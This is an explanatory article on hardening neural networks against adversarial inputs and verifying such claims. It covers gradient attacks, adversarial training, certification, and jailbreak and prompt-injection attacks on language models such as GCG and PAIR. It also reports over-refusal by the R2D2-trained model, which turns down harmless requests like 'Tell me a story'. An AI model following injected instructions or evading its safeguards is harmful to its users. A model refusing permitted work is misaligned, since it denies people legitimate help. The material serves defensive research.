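# Hardening neural networks against adversarial inputs, and how a hardening claim can be verified

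## What it means to say that a model is hardened

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that a developer sets by training the network on examples. Neural networks now label images, screen files for malware and hold conversations. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make them fail. Hardening is anything a developer does to reduce those failures. A *hardening claim* is a developer's statement that a named model resists a named class of adversarial inputs to a stated degree. A *verifier* is the party that has to check the claim, such as a regulator or a customer with no reason to take the developer's word.

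An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong output. Developers harden models against adversarial examples in three main ways. They train the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to answer them correctly. They run a certifier, a program that computes certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a given input alters the output. Or they transform or filter the model's inputs and outputs.

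### From spam filters to language models

The problem is older than the current generation of networks. At a spam conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could be used to find words that would get a message past another. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, gave evidence against many researchers' hope that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool. Their attack uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the classifier's score changes as each part of the input changes. They used it to alter malicious PDF files step by step until the classifier accepted them as harmless. They added that an attacker who cannot see the classifier can collect similar data, train a substitute and compute the gradient on that.

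The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' 2013 paper on image classifiers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for very small changes to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. The network labelled every photograph in one altered set an ostrich, although the photographs showed quite different things. On some datasets, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Other networks often mislabelled the same altered images, including networks with a different design or different training data.

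A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation and an attack that needed much less computation. In their best-known example, they changed each colour value in a picture of a panda by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a Google network, labelled it a gibbon.

Language models introduced new forms of failure. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards should block. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them against its user's interest. Attackers don't need to start from an innocent input and alter it slightly in either case, which greatly affects what a developer can promise.

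### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation needs only arithmetic. Suppose a classifier takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so its input is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight, which is either 0.01 or -0.01, and adds up the products. It answers "cat" if the total, called the score, is above zero and "dog" if it is below.

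An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range, too little for anyone to notice in a single pixel. To push the score up, the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one. Each change then adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, and because all of them push the same way the total is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A picture of a dog that scored −0.5 now scores +0.46, so the classifier labels it "cat". (Pixels already at full black or white have less room to change, which slightly reduces the shift.) If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still have no resistance to someone who knows its weights.

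In general, if a model has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and each input can change by at most ε, the score can move by up to ε·*m*·*n*. Adding inputs therefore increases the shift without making any single change more visible. With weights of the same size, an image 224 pixels square would give a shift of about 47.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. After changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, which people can see but which leave the digits easy to read, it got 99% wrong. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Their *fast gradient sign method* treats a network as if it were linear around the input. It computes the gradient of the network's error and moves every pixel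 by ε in whichever direction raises the error. The method's frequent success supports their explanation but hasn't settled the matter. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a critique of the whole field, that researchers still struggle to fully understand why the vulnerability exists.

### Threat models, distances and accuracy

The toy attacker wanted any wrong answer, knew the weights and could move each input by 8/255. This description is a *threat model*, an account of what the attacker wants, knows, can query and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, either no experiment can contradict the developer's claim or any experiment can, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

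The changed versions of an input that the threat model allows form its *perturbation set*. For images, researchers usually define the set by a distance. In the notation of a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, slightly rearranged, the set around an image *x* is

B(*x*, ε) = { *x*′ : ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel value of *x*′ between 0 and 1 }.

Two distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers by the full amount, which comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change many numbers slightly or a few numbers a lot. On the toy classifier, changing every number equally up to that limit moves the score by 0.28, while changing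 one number by half its range moves the score by only 0.005. Showing resistance within one of these limits does not show it within the other, so a claim that gives ε without naming the distance is close to meaningless.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still gets right under a named attack and perturbation set. Some papers instead give the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to get wrong. If a model labels 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack causes it to mislabel 3,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 80%, its robust accuracy is 50% and the attack success rate is 37.5%. A verifier needs clean accuracy alongside the other figures because a model that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer under attack, and neither does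 a language model that refuses every request.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with *white-box access* has the weights and gradients, while one with *black-box access* has only inputs and outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a grey zone for attackers who know, for example, a model's design but not its weights. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, applies the division to language models. Its black-box attackers send prompts, read the replies and refusals and try again, perhaps practising on a substitute model, while its white-box attackers optimise a prompt directly against the weights. Most outsiders face conditions closer to black-box access, but Carlini and colleagues tell developers to assume that the attacker knows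 how the defence works. This follows the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

### Why a distance suits text badly

Distance works tolerably for images because a small enough change to the pixels leaves a cat looking like a cat, so the same answer is correct for the whole perturbation set. Text has no distance with that property. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and preserve it. Any limit on the number of edits will therefore include some texts that require a different answer and exclude many that require the same one. Counting changed words makes sense in narrow cases. Biggio and colleagues suggest it for spam, where a spammer who changes too many words no longer conveys the intended message.

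The difficulty is more basic for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers limit the changes to an image because the right answer depends on the image. But a developer wants a language model never to produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. Attackers use role play, very long inputs and conversations of many turns. Someone who plants a prompt injection has much the same freedom over the page or email that contains it. A successful attack is also hard to define. An image label is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do this. Some of these automatic judges count any reply short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless.

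The ball was an imperfect fit for images too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or put a border round it, since the viewers don't mind. The paper describes a range of attackers, from one who may make only changes that no human could detect to one who may submit any input. Most research on defences had assumed an attacker near the first extreme, whereas a jailbreaker is near the second.

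*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what goes wrong when developers train for the wrong set. It covers models that score text, including ones that rank search results. Stronger training against word swaps forced attackers to make more swaps, but it did not reliably protect against inserted content, and for some models more of this training was associated with worse results. Transfer in the other direction was better in one case. Among reward models, which grade other models' answers, training against inserted content also helped against swaps.

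Researchers usually defend the distance ball as a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly but argue that a model which fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker. This argument is fair for images, but the field has no agreed minimum of this kind for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues note that researchers could define one, for instance by allowing only a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred to study attackers without limits. So a hardening claim about a language model tends to refer to a list of attacks or a category of forbidden requests, whereas a claim about an image classifier can refer to an exact set of inputs.

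### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer announces that a model "is robust to adversarial attack". The announcement could mean any of the following:

- the developer trained the model in a certain way;
- the model withstood certain attacks;
- no input in a stated set can change the model's output;
- the model in use is the one that somebody examined.

People run these together constantly, and it does harm, because evidence that destroys one of them can leave another untouched.

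**Training.** Records, code or data that don't match the developer's account would refute a claim about how a model was trained. So would a faithful rerun of the procedure that produces different weights, provided the procedure is exactly repeatable, which training often is not. An adversarial example would not refute the claim, because a model can be trained as described and still be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples and cut its error under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The training method is evidence of the developer's effort, but a verifier has to examine the model to find out how well it resists attack.

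**Attacks withstood.** The developer reports, for example, 50% robust accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small fast gradient sign steps and moves the result back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves. A single adversarial example can't refute this claim because, as Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, the reported figure already allows for failures, in this case on half of all inputs. A rerun of the same attack on the same test images would refute it if the accuracy were clearly lower.

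A stronger attack leaves the reported result accurate but refutes the conclusion most readers drew from it, that the model gets half of its inputs right whatever an attacker does within the limit. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Carlini and colleagues therefore give little weight to a defence that has faced only standard attacks and ask for *adaptive* ones, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. They also judge attacks by the limits the developer stated. If a developer claims resistance up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, a successful attack at a greater distance is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. Most hardening rests on this kind of empirical evidence. Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the field's advances in defence as empirical and limited, adopted because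 they appear to work.

Some inputs can also be much less protected than the average suggests. Jung and Szyller selected 1% of a classifier's training images, choosing ones likely to lie near the boundary between two labels, and mislabelled them before adversarial training. They then looked for changes within 8/255 that would bring the original label back. They succeeded for 91.1% of the images whose wrong label the model had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded for 36.8% of the images that the model had labelled correctly. The gap does not make the ordinary figure wrong, because the mislabelled images were picked for their fragility, but it does mean that the figure is no guide to the worst-protected inputs. An ordinary attack would also be unlikely to uncover a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trainer has planted and that only a secret key or a chosen condition switches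 on.

Calling a model hardened can mean that no input in a stated set changes its output. This claim covers every member of the set, including those no attacker has tried, so one counterexample refutes it. If a certificate covers all changes of up to 8/255 to a particular photograph, a single image within that distance that receives a different label proves the certificate false and casts doubt on every other certificate from the same certifier. Certificates that hold only with a stated probability call for more care. An adversarial example just outside the set, or one built from a different photograph, does not refute the claim. A missing certificate does not refute robustness either, since the certifier may have failed to find a proof. A certificate guarantees only that the output stays the same, so the output may still be wrong.

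**The model in use.** An identity claim, that the service runs the same weights the examiner saw, can't be supported by attacks or certificates, because it isn't about adversarial examples. The clearest way to refute it is with a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. If the weights in service don't match the value, the claim is false. Without a commitment, a verifier can send the same inputs to both models and compare the replies, but this is weaker evidence whether or not the replies match. Many services add randomness to their answers, so a difference may be innocent, and a substitute could agree on a thousand inputs yet behave differently on others. Rando and colleagues observe that outside researchers usually reach a whole system with filters around the model, and that developers of closed models often update them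 without announcing it, so researchers can't tell which version they tested. A certificate for the old weights doesn't protect users after such an update.

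## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training means generating attacks against a network during training and updating its weights on the attacked inputs. It is the most widely studied way to harden an image classifier, and the leading models on public robustness leaderboards rely on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an early example, a digit classifier, using a single fast gradient sign step as the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues turned the idea into a general method by defining exactly what the training should achieve.

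### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the *loss* small on average. The loss, L(θ, *x*, *y*), is a number that measures how badly the network does on an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image with the worst member of its perturbation set:

min over θ of E [ max over *x*′ in B(*x*, ε) of L(θ, *x*′, *y*) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights that do well even then.

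If a trainer could push the inner maximum close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. But nobody knows how to compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Since an attack can miss the worst image, the trainer works with an underestimate and gets no guarantee. (Certified training works with an overestimate instead.)

To gauge the size of the underestimate, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of five images from 100,000 random starting points in its perturbation set. The attacks ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss. The experiment is reasonable evidence about gradient attacks, but as they acknowledged, it can't rule out isolated points with higher loss that such attacks don't reach.

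### One training step

Their attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each small batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Add a random change to each image, anywhere within the perturbation set.
2. Take a fast gradient sign step of a small size α, so that every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by resetting any value that has left it to the nearest allowed value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *K* steps in all.
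4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked images, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) ),

where Π is the projection. Take a single pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The value may go anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A later step may bring it down again, because the best direction for one pixel depends on what the others have done. This is the advantage over a single large step, which fixes every direction at the outset. The random start also varies the attack each time the same image comes round.

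Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which image has the highest loss. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

The paper reports tests of the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and seven attack steps. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. For handwritten digits, with a much larger limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

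Network size also mattered. A small network that could learn the digits with ordinary training learned nothing useful under PGD training and gave every image the same label. The likely reason is that a simple boundary can separate two groups of points but still cut through the boxes of radius ε around them. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated.

### The cost, and what happens when trainers cut it

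An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with ten attack steps per weight update takes about eleven times as much computation.

This is a slight overcount, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count a forward pass as one unit of computation, a full backward pass as two, and a backward pass without weight gradients as one. An ordinary training step then takes 3 units. Ten attack steps take 20, so with the weight update the total is 23, nearly eight times as much. Their own version, which has a more elaborate loss, takes 27 units, or nine times as much. Wang, Li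 and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates for the field as a whole that range from 3 to 30 times. The developer does all of this extra computation during training, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of its design.

One way to reduce the computation in adversarial training is to take a single attack step of full size. Another is to reuse gradients, since one backward pass can supply both the next change to the image and the next change to the weights. One-step training can work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, includes a one-step CIFAR-10 model from 2020 with 43.21% robust accuracy, which is close to Mądry and colleagues' figure and took a fraction of the computation.

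One-step adversarial training can also collapse. Suppose that, along the direction of the gradient, the loss is 0.1 at the original image, rises to 3 at a distance of 4/255 and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. A one-step attack jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is low, so training has nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 2/255 finds the peak at 4/255. One-step training can create this pattern because it lowers the loss only at the end of the jump. Mądry and colleagues saw the result at large ε: networks that had learned the narrow range of examples the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. The collapse can happen within a single pass through the training data, after many passes of apparently normal progress, in which case researchers call it *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy on the training attack rises as real robustness disappears, so a developer who monitors only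 the training attack will mistake the collapse for success.

Milder versions are harder to spot. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a large network with 52.22% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack, slightly above a medium-sized network's 51.50%, but only 43.78% against the standard benchmark attack. Retraining the large network with a two-step attack raised its benchmark accuracy to 47.60%.

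One-step attacks are safer when ε is small, because the loss is then close to linear across the perturbation set. Wang and colleagues relied on this for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes and for which ε is usually 4/255. They trained for a long time on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a trial with a mid-sized network, using three-step attacks in the first stage as well doubled that stage's computation, but robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%.

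### TRADES

The min–max objective trains only on attacked images. *TRADES*, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the errors a network makes without an attack from those the attack causes. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, for instance, had a robust error of 26.29%, made up of the 6.32% of test images it mislabelled before any attack and the 19.97% it mislabelled only when attacked.

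TRADES has one term for each:

L(θ, *x*, *y*) + β · max over *x*′ in B(*x*, ε) of KL( *p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*′) ).

*p*(*x*) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the possible labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if some allowed change to the image shifts the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The weight β sets how much accuracy on ordinary images the trainer will give up for steadier answers. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large β means the correct labels have little effect on training.

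In practice, the effect of β is less predictable than the formula suggests. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several values on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points. Raising it to 6 lowered both, to 93.07% clean and 70.69% robust. Earlier work on a different design had found 5 to be best. So the useful range depends on the network, and past a certain point, raising β lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

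### Robust overfitting and how trainers reduce it

In a long run of adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images eventually starts to fall, even while the training loss is still improving and clean accuracy holds steady. This is called *robust overfitting*. The network is learning to resist attacks on the images in its training set, and that resistance doesn't carry over to new ones. The simplest remedy is to stop early. A widely copied 2023 recipe by Zekai Wang and colleagues sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every pass through the training data, and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy on them.

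A second remedy is to average the weights. The trainer keeps a running average θ̄ beside the weights θ that are being updated, and after each update sets

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ.

Bartoldson and colleagues used τ = 0.995, which averages the weights over roughly the last 200 updates. Each update fits the latest batch of attacked images a little too closely, and averaging cancels much of this. The developer releases the averaged weights, θ̄. Averaging adds almost no computation and has become routine, so its separate contribution is hard to determine from recent results.

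The larger gains came from more training images, most of them artificial. The 2023 recipe generates up to 50 million new images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. This model was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports robust accuracy of 55.27% without generated images, 63.35% with one million, 67.31% with 20 million and 70.69% with 50 million. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.62% to 93.25%.

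Not all of that is due to the images, because the networks and the length of training also changed. But doubling the training time on the same million images added only 0.61 points, so longer training alone does not account for it. Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fixing the network and the number of passes and varying only the mix of real and generated images. With real images alone, the transformer classified 77.16% of unaltered images correctly and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images to every real one, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. With no real images, they were 94.41% and 73.56%.

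Training on generated images works surprisingly well, given that the generator was trained only on photographs the classifier already had. Variety must be part of the reason, since a network can't memorise pictures that rarely repeat during training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic generated images gave better robustness. Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the main reason for the benefit, and point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Without using any generated images, they also raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% by training the classifier to make its internal representation of an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's.

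### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained more than 200 networks of a common design, the WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of weights *N*, numbers of training images *D* and qualities of generated image, and fitted curves of the form

loss = A / *N*ᵃ + B / *D*ᵇ + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E remains however large they get. Both B and E fall as the images improve. With good images, a developer should increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many weights beat it, 71.59% to 70.69%, with the same amount of training computation.

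The researchers' best model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record in 2024. Increasing size alone seemed unlikely to raise robust accuracy much further. The scaling curves levelled off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

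The curves may flatten near 90% rather than 100% because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. An altered horse, for example, could look like a different animal. Three members of the team looked for such cases among the 2,629 test images on which the attack had fooled their model. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the attacked test set would average 90.46%, almost exactly where the curves flattened. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. Leaving these out raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%.

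The agreement between the two figures is striking, but it depends on three people, who also wrote the study, and on an untested assumption about the other 7,371 images. The images were also built to fool the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. It is still hard to dismiss the basic finding that, at 8/255 on images this small, the perturbation set includes some images for which the answer scored as wrong is correct. A reported robust accuracy of 98% on this test would therefore be suspect.

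In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing image models, nearly all of them trained in the ordinary way rather than adversarially, on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks drew geometric patterns over pictures, pasted in objects or changed the style, without using gradients or keeping within a small ε. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.4 points lower. At the rate for data, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by less than 14 points, and some of that is due to model size, because bigger models tended to be trained on the bigger datasets. The experiment did not measure how adversarial training scales, but the results suggest that ordinary growth in training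 data improves robustness only slowly.

### The best results so far

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 hardened models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and found none newer than 2024. The top entry adds a step after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. In 2025, Wu and colleagues came within a third of a percentage point of that entry using a large transformer, with much better clean accuracy. Their training run covered about as many images as Bartoldson and colleagues' did, so the improvement over 73.71% comes more from the network's design than from additional data.

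Robustness on ImageNet had more room to improve. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) showed that small design changes matter there, most of all replacing the layer that first cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues then scaled up to a network with a billion weights and more than a billion captioned images from the web. Their result is well above the best entry in Bunzel's survey. Huang and colleagues' 2026 models are far smaller and improve on their own baselines but don't beat the record.

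| Limit | Result | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Top RobustBench entry, 2024, in Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
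| | Top RobustBench entry, 2024, in Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| | Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 76.30% | 56.42% |

The 2017 figure was measured with a 20-step PGD attack and would be lower under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used for the other figures. Even the best CIFAR-10 models misclassify about a quarter of the test images when attacked with changes too small for most people to notice.

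### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training optimizes a network to resist only the kinds of changes included in training. The most direct evidence comes from tests at a larger ε than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained at ε = 0.3, held up well to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. A developer who trains at 8/255 therefore needs a separate test to support any claim about 12/255.

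A network trained to resist attacks under one distance measure can also be much less robust under another than a network trained for that other measure. According to Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet trained within the usual ℓ∞ limit had a robust accuracy of 70.69% within that limit and 69.78% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The same design reaches 84.97% on the ℓ2 test when trained for ℓ2. Gains in one distance can also come at the expense of another. When Huang and colleagues added generated images to the training of an ImageNet transformer, its ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 51.62% to 54.88%, while its ℓ2 robust accuracy fell from 53.26% to 50.75%.

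Scale improves robustness to types of attack not used in training, but does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' billion-weight model, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 70.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2. Its robust accuracy was 46.7% against changes limited by ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the individual changes. This was still about 13 points higher than that of any earlier ℓ∞-trained model.

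The same pattern holds for attacks that such distances don't describe. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs with coloured geometric masks drawn over them. The networks became robust to masks in new shapes but not in new colours. In each case, robustness extended somewhat beyond the training attacks, in directions that would have been hard to predict.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

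Papers on hardened models usually report clean accuracy without an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel added that comparison. The last column below covers only hardened models for which there is a result from an ordinary model of identical design.

| Benchmark | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
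| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and the loss of accuracy there is large. The ImageNet figure fits with *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, where the same networks' accuracy fell by about 10% when they trained on attacked images.

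Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove this gap. According to Bunzel, the argument that they could not originated in a 2019 analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. To illustrate the argument, suppose each picture of a cat or a dog has one strong clue that points to the right animal 95% of the time and that no small change can alter. The picture also has 10,000 weak clues, each of which is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but leans towards the right answer by 0.03. The average of the weak clues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it points to the right animal 99.9% of the time.

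If an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.06, their average points to the wrong animal as strongly as it pointed to the right one, and a classifier that relies on it is right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. An attacked dog's weak clues look exactly like a cat's, so a classifier that follows those clues on ordinary pictures must be wrong on attacked ones. In this example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, even with more data or a larger network.

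The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear whether photographs are like this. People can read most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so enough reliable information survives the attack to support both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. On this view, today's networks fall short because they need more data, more capacity or a better training objective. Some researchers also attribute part of the problem to the definition of robustness, which requires the original label across the whole perturbation set. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images partly support this criticism, because the group saw signs that attacks during training also produce such images, which teach the network wrong answers.

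Results from the past few years support the second view, at least for the sizes of gap that Bunzel measured. The two kinds of accuracy rose together when trainers added generated images and again when they changed the network, which could not have happened if a gain in one always meant a fixed loss in the other. Wu and colleagues' model, at 95.76%, nearly matches the 96.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary WideResNet of a common size, but that WideResNet was trained without generated images, and the best ordinary models reach 99.5%. On ImageNet, likewise, Wang and colleagues' 83.9% would have been respectable for an ordinary network a few years earlier but is 7 points behind the best. Training one design on the same large set of images with and without attacks would settle more of the question. Bunzel calls for ordinary and hardened models to be tested in a common evaluation. Until that exists,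 a developer's claim that hardening lowers accuracy by two points depends mainly on which ordinary model is used for comparison.

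## Training language models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection

Adversarial training works on images because the trainer can find a strong attack in a few gradient steps and knows that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Trainers have neither advantage with language models. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 3% but can only swap one token for another. As *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes, the step that turns text into tokens is not differentiable, so a trainer can't apply gradient attacks to text directly.

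Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known way around this, uses gradients only to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on hundreds of them to see which works best. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues counted 2,570 passes through the network for five rounds of this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), whereas ten gradient steps of the kind used on images take 20 passes.

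The goal is different too. The model should withhold help with certain requests, and many replies would do that, so trainers usually pick a stock refusal and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A typical loss is

−log *p*(refusal | attacked request) + log *p*(harmful answer | attacked request) − log *p*(helpful answer | ordinary request),

where *p*(*a* | *b*) is the probability that the model gives reply *a* to prompt *b*. The first term rewards refusal under attack and the second penalises the harmful answer. Without the third, a model could do very well by refusing everything.

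### Training on attacks written in words

R2D2, a 2024 method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, uses GCG attacks in this loss. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a model trained this way and Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on the same base, on 40 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 75% of the requests against Zephyr and none against the R2D2 model. But PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the replies, still succeeded on 60% against the R2D2 model, compared with 87.5% against Zephyr.

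The R2D2 model also answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests. Most of its training requests were commands, and it had learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. Standard tests can miss this *over-refusal*. Developers often run MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions and Zephyr refused none. So an unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that a hardened model is still useful in conversation.

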